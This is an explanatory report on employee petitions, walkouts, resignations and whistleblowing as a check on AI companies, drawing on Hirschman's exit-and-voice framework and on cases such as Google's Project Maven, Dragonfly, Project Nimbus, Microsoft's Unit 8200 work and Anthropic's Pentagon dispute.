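# Employee protest and departures as a check on AI companies

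## What staff can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Since about 2018, employees of companies that build AI have repeatedly tried to change what their employers do with it. They have signed petitions, walked out, resigned, threatened to resign together, given documents to the press, testified before legislators and founded rival companies. Some of these disputes concern work for armies, police forces and immigration agencies. Others concern research ethics, or the fear that companies are building very powerful systems faster than they can make them safe. In an early and much-cited case, Google chose not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, after its staff protested in 2018. Even with so many protests, it is hard to establish how much they constrain companies, because companies change course for many reasons and sometimes change back.

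A few employers come up repeatedly. Google, whose main business is search and advertising, owns Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops its Gemini models. Co-founder Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and later became a company. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, which makes the Claude models. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing to businesses and governments and is a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of frontier AI companies, which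 train the most capable general-purpose models.

### Why employees might be a check

Outsiders often learn about a project only after the company has signed the contract or released the product. The engineers who build it know earlier, and they can judge whether it will work as the company claims. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) bases its case for staff pressure on this combination of technical expertise and inside knowledge. It contrasts staff pressure with more familiar tools of AI ethics, such as audits and checklists, which mostly depend on the company's consent and so tend to fail when money is at stake. The paper gives the example of Facebook, which for several days around the US election of November 2020 demoted news sources it considered untrustworthy. Misinformation fell, but so did use of the site, and by the end of the month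 Facebook had largely restored the old settings. The public knows about this because employees discussed it anonymously.

A company also needs its employees' work. Hassabis told an interviewer in 2019 that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". He said researchers were scarce, so each had a good deal of power. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) opens with that remark and traces the early successes of AI staff partly to their bargaining power, meaning their ability to hurt an employer that disagrees with them. Belfield also describes military AI in the United States as a three-player game, in which the government, company managers and employees must all agree before widespread collaboration can begin. He suggests that managers and officials seem to have assumed they didn't need the employees' agreement.

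Employees are not a neutral or representative body. They chose to work for the company, many of them own part of it, and they disagree. Belfield notes a continuing debate among AI researchers about whether to do military work at all. An executive can fairly reply that nobody elected the employees, and that an elected government should decide which tools its army needs. Workers also have very unequal power. Belfield cites the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, on the gap between a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and a contractor who does piecework through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

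### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee quits. Voice means trying to "change, rather than escape from" the objectionable state of affairs, in Hirschman's phrase, which Belfield quotes. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they could leave, which gives voice time to work. In disputes at AI companies, exit needs a narrower definition, which is leaving because one objects to what the organisation does. A researcher who moves for a higher salary does not count.

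Hirschman thought that easy exit can weaken voice, so more exit does not always mean more pressure. In one of his examples, a public school is in decline, and the parents who care most about quality, and who could say exactly what has gone wrong, are the first to pay for a private school. The public school loses its best-informed critics but little money, so it has no strong reason to improve. Officials may even prefer having fewer complaints. Similarly, if the researchers most worried about safety leave an AI company one after another, the people left to raise concerns are the ones who worried less.

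Exit also does little when every seller has the same fault. Hirschman's example was a market with a few carmakers that all made unsafe cars. Drivers could switch brands for years without making any of the cars safer. Dissenters in the AI industry see a similar problem. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Huamani reported. Someone who believes this has no safety reason to move from one to the other.

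Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had merged two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, since a person can leave and still speak out, or stay and say nothing. Hirschman later conceded part of the point in writing about East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration led many of those who stayed to protest in the streets. Coxon's resignation had a small effect of the same kind. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The two may have held these views for years, but the resignation gave them an occasion to state them in public.

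Loyalty is the least settled part of Hirschman's scheme. He had customers and members in mind, and expected the loyal ones to complain rather than leave. But an employee's manager may take a complaint for disloyalty, so loyal employees sometimes keep quiet. Employees at AI companies can also have an unusual reason to stay. Fortune describes the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so their own company is the best hope of building very powerful AI safely. Believing this gives employees a reason to stay and argue, but also to tolerate a lot they disagree with.

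Later political scientists were more sceptical about voice. Using a formal model, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder concluded in 2017 that complaints move a government only if the citizen would lose less by leaving than by giving up what is in dispute, and the government would lose more from the citizen's departure than from conceding. The main objection is that people sometimes organise because they cannot leave, as when a government raises the price of water several times over. Both accounts apply to some extent to AI companies. A researcher with three job offers resembles the citizen in the model, while a contractor with none has to organise with others.

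### The channels

Petitions and walkouts are the most common forms of voice. Boag and colleagues took the entries tagged "ethics" in an archive of collective action by technology workers, up to 2021, and grouped them into 150 actions. Of these, 73 were letters and petitions, 13 were assemblies, 11 were protest strikes, and nine were cases in which workers set up an institution, such as a union. The archive draws mainly on English-language news, so it misses objections that were never reported, and it leans towards white-collar staff. Even so, the preference for letters is clear, and it matters because companies can easily ignore a letter. Boag and colleagues cite a rule from the American labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power". A vocal minority of janitors could win demands that cost little to grant, but nurses who want more staff on every ward may have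 to strike.

In a collective exit, many people leave, or threaten to leave, together. The threat is a use of voice, and it avoids the problem in Hirschman's school example because the critics are still employed when they make it. If they leave, the company loses a working team, which may start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), research programmes depend on trust and long-standing teams, and frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain.

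People also resign, alone or in teams. In a small survey of British technology workers that Belfield cites, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products that they thought might harm society, against 5% of technology workers as a whole. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, and most such departures get no public notice. They are also hard to distinguish from ordinary job changes. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Axios attributes the general turnover to money, computing power, influence over what a company builds and, for some, ideological differences. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the laboratory's restructuring followed delayed models and several high-profile exits. Departures like these can hurt a company even if nobody leaves in protest. A resignation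 works as protest only if the person gives reasons, in public or at least to the managers who could act on them.

Insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public are whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers thirty cases from a range of industries. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. The whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies as their cases went on. Only 13% reported anonymously, and between 43% and 57% suffered career harm. The share who reported anonymously is probably understated, because the cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers and people who stay hidden seldom become notable.

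Last, employees can appeal to courts and governments. They can sue, support other people's lawsuits, testify, or campaign for a law. A court or legislature can compel a company to act, which colleagues can't do, but this route is slow. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 of these researchers had signed it. He credits researchers with a key part in bringing the issue before the United Nations, but five years after the letter there was still no ban.

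### Judging the result

An invented example shows what we must consider when judging whether a protest worked. Corvane, a company with 3,000 employees, makes software that finds objects in aerial photographs. It signs a three-year contract with a border police force to map floods and to track people who are on foot. Six hundred employees sign a letter asking Corvane to cancel the whole contract. The company's response will fall into one of four categories.

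| Outcome | What the company does | What it would look like at Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Drops or undoes the decision that staff opposed | Corvane cancels the contract |
| Partial concession | Changes part of the decision, or its terms, and keeps the rest | Corvane keeps the flood mapping and drops the tracking of people |
| Procedural change | Changes its rules or review process and leaves the disputed decision standing | Corvane sets up an ethics board for future contracts and carries out this one in full |
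| No change | Carries on as before | Corvane thanks the signatories and carries out the contract |

Suppose Corvane drops the tracking after eight weeks. This is a partial concession, but three further tests can show that it is a much smaller victory than a campaigner might claim at that point.

Attribution is the question of how far staff caused the outcome. Suppose that in the week before Corvane's announcement, a newspaper reported that the software kept mistaking shepherds for smugglers, and a large customer complained. The staff's letter may have caused the company to retreat, or only sped up a retreat that managers already wanted. The order of events, internal records and the behaviour of similar companies that had the bad press without the protest all help to settle which. The company's own explanation deserves some suspicion, because admitting that a protest worked would encourage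 more of them.

The same difficulty arises with the campaign against police use of facial recognition, which Boag and colleagues count as a success. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to law enforcement. Amazon kept selling it until June 2020, when it announced a one-year pause amid mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd and one day after IBM had said it would leave the business. Boag and colleagues credit years of work by academics, civil rights groups and employees. Given this timing, the employees' letter looks like a contributing cause at best.

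Observers can also give staff too little credit. Clark and the Golders illustrate their model with the Wallenbergs, a family that controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments knew the family could move its money abroad, so they kept taxes on invested capital low without being asked. Likewise, if Corvane's managers turn down the next police contract because they remember the letter, there will be no protest or reversal to count.

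A concession is durable if it is still in force years later. Corvane's concession is real but lasts two years. By then the company has a new chief executive, half of the signatories have left, and it signs a contract that includes tracking. Amazon's pause was more durable, since the company extended it indefinitely in May 2021. But Boag and colleagues warn that without legislation, a vendor can resume sales once it no longer fears the backlash.

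The remaining test is substitution, or whether another company takes over the work. If a rival of Corvane's supplies the tracking four months later, the people crossing the border are under much the same surveillance as before. The employees have kept their own company out of it and won a delay, which may be worth having, but they have not stopped the practice. To stop it, they would need the other suppliers to refuse too, which occasionally happens. In December 2016, after Donald Trump had spoken of tracking Muslims in the United States, technology workers circulated a pledge not to help build databases that would single people out by religion or national origin, and 2,843 of them signed it. Until then, Twitter had been the only large technology company to publicly oppose such a registry. Facebook, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others followed. The administration never pursued the registry,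 although nobody has shown that the companies' refusal was the reason.

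## Petitions and walkouts at Google, 2018 to 2019

Between February 2018 and April 2019, Google had four large disputes with its staff, over AI for drone footage, a censored search engine for China, the handling of sexual harassment, and an outside council on AI ethics. Google made concessions each time, though it seldom met all of the staff's demands, and other people were usually pressing the company as well.

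### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. It wanted machine-learning software to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, first reported Google's involvement. It described a system for detecting up to 38 categories of object and tracking individuals as they came and went. The military had reportedly used the system against the Islamic State since December 2017.

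Google won its share of the work in September 2017, on an 18-month contract that ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia firm. In internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), executives debated whether to announce the contract. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google's cloud division, feared that it would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who sold to the government, predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms, but Google did not announce the contract.

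Google's executives gave very different figures for the value of the Maven contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, later told staff that it was "only" $9 million. Black wrote in her email that Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million, and mentioned a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept interpreted the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole of Maven, which had $221 million in funding for fiscal 2020. Either way, the first contract was worth less to Google than what might follow it. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, and wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

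Many employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when someone described it on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron's article followed on 6 March. Google replied that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the software flagged images for people to review, and that the uses were "non-offensive". The point about open source was partly right, since the Pentagon could have gone on using such software without Google, but the Pentagon was also getting help from Google's engineers. A leaked timeline records a visit to a drone base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and continual work with the military to improve it, including its user interface.

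The staff letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", according to the text in IT-Online (2018). Greene had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once Google delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also rejected the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, because they thought Google's history and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. They warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

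The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April, Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) more than 4,000 on 2 June. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then employed about 85,000 people, so fewer than one in twenty had signed.

About a dozen employees also resigned. One told Gizmodo, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Some thought that work with potentially lethal consequences should be left to humans, and others that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Several complained that executives had become less open and listened less. Staff were still waiting for an ethics policy that Google had promised within weeks. Many of those leaving wrote accounts of their reasons, which colleagues gathered in an internal document, using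 their resignations to add force to their objections.

In response to the dispute, Greene and other managers held debates with speakers for and against Maven, and the company maintained that the technology was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. In mid-May, Google still showed no sign of giving way, but outside pressure was growing. The Tech Workers Coalition had started a petition in April that was also aimed at Amazon and IBM. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics had signed a letter calling on Google to end the contract. This was the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* from ICRAC, a group of researchers who campaign for arms control in robotics. On 31 May, the leaked emails appeared and undercut what Greene had told staff about the contract's size.

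The next day Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". She also said that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). This case is among the best evidence that staff changed a decision, because Google had a commercial interest in staying and Greene herself pointed to the backlash. The press also mattered a good deal, but it relied on insiders for the story from the start, so its influence is hard to separate from that of staff.

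Google did only part of what the letter asked. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) refused to cancel the contract early, saying that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", and the work continued until March 2019. This can still be called a reversal, because Google gave up the growth that had made a small contract attractive.

### The AI Principles

The second demand, for a policy, produced a narrower result. On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which consist of seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

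- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies intended for uses that would breach generally recognised human rights or international law.

The staff had wanted Google to renounce all "warfare technology", but in its AI Principles document Google committed to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording on weapons and surveillance also left much open to interpretation. Software that labels objects in drone footage helps people decide where to strike, but Google could argue that causing injury was not the software's principal purpose. Greene wrote that Google would finish its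 work on Maven in a way "consistent with our AI principles", so the company evidently did not think the Principles ruled that work out. The Principles also gave staff and outsiders no part in judging hard cases, for which Google set up internal reviews.

This was a partial concession, but it influenced Google's decisions for some years. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the Maven dispute made Google wary of US defence projects in general. The company removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks.

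### Withdrawal from the JEDI bid

The Principles had their first public test within four months, over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years to build the Pentagon's cloud computing system. In October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete.

Google gave two reasons for withdrawing, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. It "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. The first reason was credible, since the winner would have little say over how the military used the system, and Pentagon officials expected to build future weapons programmes on it. Staff may have been partly responsible for the second. Earlier that year, a group of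 cloud engineers later known as the "Group of Nine" had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates sensitive systems from other networks. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told them he would postpone the feature, although another source said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope. Without it, Google risked keeping a "Moderate" government security rating while Amazon and Microsoft had products rated "High", according to Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018).

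Unlike the letter, which drew thousands of signatures, the engineers' refusal involved only nine people, who at least delayed work the company needed by declining to do it. Their refusal only partly explains why Google trailed its rivals in certification, though. Conger and Cameron had already noted in March 2018 that Google lacked a cloud product for secret data, which its two main rivals offered.

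Google also had commercial reasons to withdraw. The Pentagon planned to give the whole contract to one company, and competitors thought the requirements favoured Amazon, which already ran the CIA's cloud. A Google representative said the company would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if several vendors could have shared the work, so the Principles did not rule out all of JEDI. Some critics also doubted that Google had withdrawn on principle, because it was still working on censored search for China (Detrick 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*).

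Events at Microsoft suggest how much the commercial position mattered. Microsoft employees also urged their company to drop its bid, in an open letter quoted in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, citing a Pentagon official's remark that JEDI was about "increasing the lethality of our department". Microsoft, which had a much better chance of winning than Google, went ahead and won. After a long legal fight with Amazon, the Pentagon cancelled the award and replaced it with a contract for several suppliers. *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle shared the new contract, worth up to $9 billion, in December 2022. Google had stayed out of the Pentagon's main cloud programme for about four years. Its staff probably helped to keep it out, but its missing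 certifications and the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier might have kept it out anyway.

### Who took over Maven

Maven continued after Google stopped building image recognition for it. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company was taking over the work. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that this unnamed company would use Google's ordinary cloud computing for part of the work, and that Google's own ethics review had approved the arrangement.

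According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team then kept using them while a different company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven.

Several other companies joined Maven or expanded their role in it. A second report that month by The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, a defence start-up. In December 2019 The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, was building AI for the drone footage. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* says that Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in. This should not have surprised Google's staff, since the leaked emails describe a five-month race among large AI companies for the original contract, and Amazon already had some Maven work.

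Palantir eventually became the main supplier. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video with satellite images, radar and intercepted communications, and marks possible targets for operators, who can approve a target and send the decision directly to a weapons system. By 2023 the Pentagon was buying the software without competition, and *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes the official notice that justified this. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion. US forces used Maven to help target air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, and again in the 2026 war with Iran, when they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

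The 2018 signatories were right that a tool for labelling footage could become part of a system for choosing targets. They kept Google from building that system, but there is little sign that they slowed the Pentagon down for long. Some of them would not consider this a failure, because they had written that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology, which is a reason to refuse the work even if someone else then does it. The campaign achieved much less for anyone who wanted to prevent AI targeting.

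### Project Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in mainland China until 2010, when it withdrew after a hacking attack and a dispute over censorship. In 2017 it secretly began building another, a phone app called Dragonfly. The app would leave out websites and search terms the Chinese government blocked, including ones about human rights and peaceful protest. A leak made the project public on 1 August 2018, and most of Google's staff learned of it from the news.

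About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month. They wrote that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work, and asked for an ethics review that included ordinary employees, independent ombudspeople, and more openness about such projects. Unlike the Maven letter, theirs did not demand cancellation. In an open reply, *Dear Google Employees*, the writer Douglas Rushkoff (2018) congratulated them and singled out their demand for information. Pichai told staff that the work was exploratory and that Google was not close to launching a search product in China. Some employees resigned, including Jack Poulson, a research scientist who later wrote the 2023 account of Palantir's contract.

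Google's privacy staff had more direct power over Dragonfly. According to press reports in December 2018, the project's engineers had been studying search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which results they would need to block. Google's privacy specialists normally review such uses of personal data, but nobody had consulted them about this one. When they found out, they confronted the managers responsible. Google then cut off the engineers' access to the data and moved several groups of them to other work. Employees who write a letter are asking managers to change their minds, whereas the privacy staff could invoke an existing company rule, and the project could not easily continue without the data.

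Politicians and human rights groups were pressing Google at the same time. Six US senators wrote to Pichai in August 2018, and Vice President Mike Pence called for an end to Dragonfly in October. In November, Amnesty International organised protests, and Google employees published a second letter, this time under their own names, supporting Amnesty and calling on Google to cancel Dragonfly. Several hundred people signed it within days. In December, Pichai told a congressional committee that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China. In July 2019, another Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

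Google reversed course, but staff deserve only part of the credit. The company needed goodwill in Washington, which gave it strong reasons to give up a project that both parties disliked, and Beijing might never have approved the app. Employees contributed mainly by exposing the secret project before launch, when it was still easy to drop, and then stopping it from using important data. The reversal had a modest effect for people in China, where the dominant search engine, Baidu, and the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing already censored their results.

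### The walkout of November 2018

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out of offices around the world. A week earlier, a newspaper had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, who created the Android phone system, $90 million when he left after an accusation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Seven main organisers put the protest together in less than three days. It was by far the largest protest in Google's history, and although it was not about AI, it shows which demands the company would grant under that much pressure.

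| Demand | What Google did |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration, which sends employees' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Dropped it for claims of sexual harassment and assault within days, and for all employees' claims in a decision announced in February 2019 |
| Commit to ending inequality in pay and opportunity | Restated its existing commitments on diversity |
| Publish a report on sexual harassment | Produced one for staff only |
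| Create a clear and inclusive process for reporting sexual misconduct | Made improvements to the existing process |
| Have the chief diversity officer answer directly to the chief executive, and put an employee representative on the board | Did neither |

Google met the demand on arbitration for its own employees and partly met two others. The arbitration change did not bind the outside firms that employed many of Google's contract workers. The demands Google refused would have cost more money or given staff a permanent share of power. This fits McAlevey's rule that expensive concessions take more power to win, and a protest of less than a day did not threaten Google's business. Several organisers later left, and two of them accused the company of retaliation.

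Google was also under other pressure to change its arbitration rule. The #MeToo movement had kept harassment at work in the news for a year. Microsoft had dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims in December 2017, and Uber and Lyft did so in May 2018, so Google was following an existing trend. In January 2019 shareholders sued Alphabet's directors over the payments to executives. But Google had kept the rule through the previous year of publicity, and made its first change one week after the walkout. Staff appear to have determined the timing, and the organisers' continued campaign probably explains why the second change went beyond harassment.

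### The ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to advise it on hard questions under its AI Principles, such as the use of facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. A group of employees objected to her public positions on transgender people and immigrants, and on 1 April they published a petition for her removal. More than 2,000 colleagues signed it. The appointment of the head of a drone company had also revived the argument over military work.

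Google dissolved the entire council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Outside academics had also signed the petition, and one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already declined to serve. Others faced public criticism for staying. The council had never met, so Google lost very little by scrapping it. Doing so also let the company avoid choosing between its staff and conservatives in Washington, who were already accusing it of political bias.

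Defenders of James's appointment, including James herself, argued that a body advising on technology for the whole public needed conservatives on it. The petitioners replied that someone who opposed legal protections for a group should not advise on how AI would treat that group. Neither side had asked Google to dissolve the council, which was a larger change than staff had sought and perhaps a worse one. Critics had reason to doubt that eight unpaid advisers without veto power would restrain Google much, but without them the company was again the only judge of whether its contracts complied with the AI Principles.

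## Protests over military and government contracts, 2021 to 2026

### Project Nimbus

Google's staff have opposed Project Nimbus for longer than any other contract. Under the $1.2 billion deal, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon Web Services agreed to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud computing to its public bodies. The terms forbid both companies to shut the service down or withhold it from particular parts of the government, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google would therefore have to break the contract to satisfy employees who objected only to the Ministry of Defense as a customer.

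Employees of both companies objected within months, publishing an anonymous letter in the Guardian in October 2021. They said more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it. They wanted their employers to pull out of Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military, because they thought the technology would make it easier to watch Palestinians and to expand Israeli settlements. A joint campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, has made much the same demands since. In April 2024 its supporters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and Google fired about 50 people afterwards.

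Google has replied that its work with Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But Breese notes that training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israeli ministries, including Defense, could use all of Google Cloud's AI tools. These included face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which tries to infer people's feelings. Both accounts may be accurate, since Google was describing the contract's purpose and the leaked materials described what customers could do with it. Staff and managers had disagreed about Maven in much the same way. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, before Google signed the contract, people inside the company had warned that its services might be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank. Google expected to earn about $525 million from the deal over seven years, a very small part of its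 revenue.

The protest spread to Google DeepMind in May 2024, when nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed an internal letter. They cited Google's AI Principles and asked managers to investigate military use of the company's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. Time, which obtained the letter, reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

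Google and Amazon have made no known concession on Nimbus. The first Maven contract lasted 18 months, so Google could satisfy its staff by letting it expire. Nimbus had an initial term of seven years, which gave the companies no early chance to withdraw quietly. Amazon, for its part, had never promised to avoid weapons work.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft gave up some work for the Israeli military, though its staff were not the main cause. A group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service, had campaigned since 2024 for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military and disclose its ties. They circulated a petition, interrupted executives at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025 and disrupted a developers' conference in May. That month Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had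 found no evidence that its technology had helped to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Within ten days Microsoft announced a new investigation by an outside law firm. Protesters then camped at its headquarters near Seattle, and on 26 August a few occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith told staff that the investigation had confirmed parts of the Guardian's report. He said Microsoft had switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry but would continue its other work for Israel,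 including on cybersecurity.

This was a partial concession, and the timing suggests that the press did more than the protesters to bring it about. Staff had campaigned for more than a year, which led to two reviews that cleared the company. Microsoft then acted seven weeks after the Guardian's article. Smith thanked the newspaper and explained that Microsoft's privacy commitments to its customers had kept the company from finding the evidence on its own. He could also invoke Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

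Insiders still mattered, because the journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on people with inside knowledge of the project. Their disclosures achieved more than the petition did. The demonstrations probably made it harder for Microsoft to let the new investigation drag on, but they cannot explain why it began. The practical effect on surveillance was small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

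### Google removes its pledge on weapons

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles, removing the list of applications it would not pursue and, with it, the promises on weapons and surveillance. The new text commits Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and allows it to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

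Hassabis announced the change with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis has also argued that the world has changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Several companies' frontier models are now widely available, and he thinks American technology companies have a duty to help the country defend itself, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*. Kent Walker, who had told staff in 2019 that another company was taking over Maven, told them in 2025 that strict prohibitions no longer suited Google's more nuanced discussions.

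These are serious reasons for working with armed forces, but the 2018 Principles already allowed a good deal of military work. The same reasons do less to justify dropping the promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms, since a democracy can defend itself without such tools.

Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed, because Google still weighed benefits against harms. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, disputed this. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argued that the point of a principle is to bind people beforehand, so that they cannot reason their way around it when it becomes inconvenient. Hassabis was right that the weighing wasn't new, since the 2018 version had applied it to technologies likely to cause overall harm. But that version had ruled out weapons without any weighing.

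The pledge, which Google's staff had won with the most successful protest in the industry's history, lasted six years and eight months. Because it was only company policy, Google could remove it without anyone's agreement. When the Pentagon asked for much broader rights over Google's models a year later, staff no longer had a written rule to cite.

### Anthropic's refusal and the joint letter

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing "any lawful use", and in late February it demanded that Anthropic drop both limits.

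Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that discourages other military contractors from using a company's products. He also raised the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before the deadline. President Trump ordered government departments to stop using Claude, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally issued the designation. No American company had received one before, according to *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

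Amodei and his managers made this decision themselves, so it was not a success for staff protest, but it gave staff elsewhere an example to cite to their own managers. Before the deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the two companies to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures on the Friday, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories gave their names. The organisers, who worked for neither company, had verified that all the signatories were current employees.

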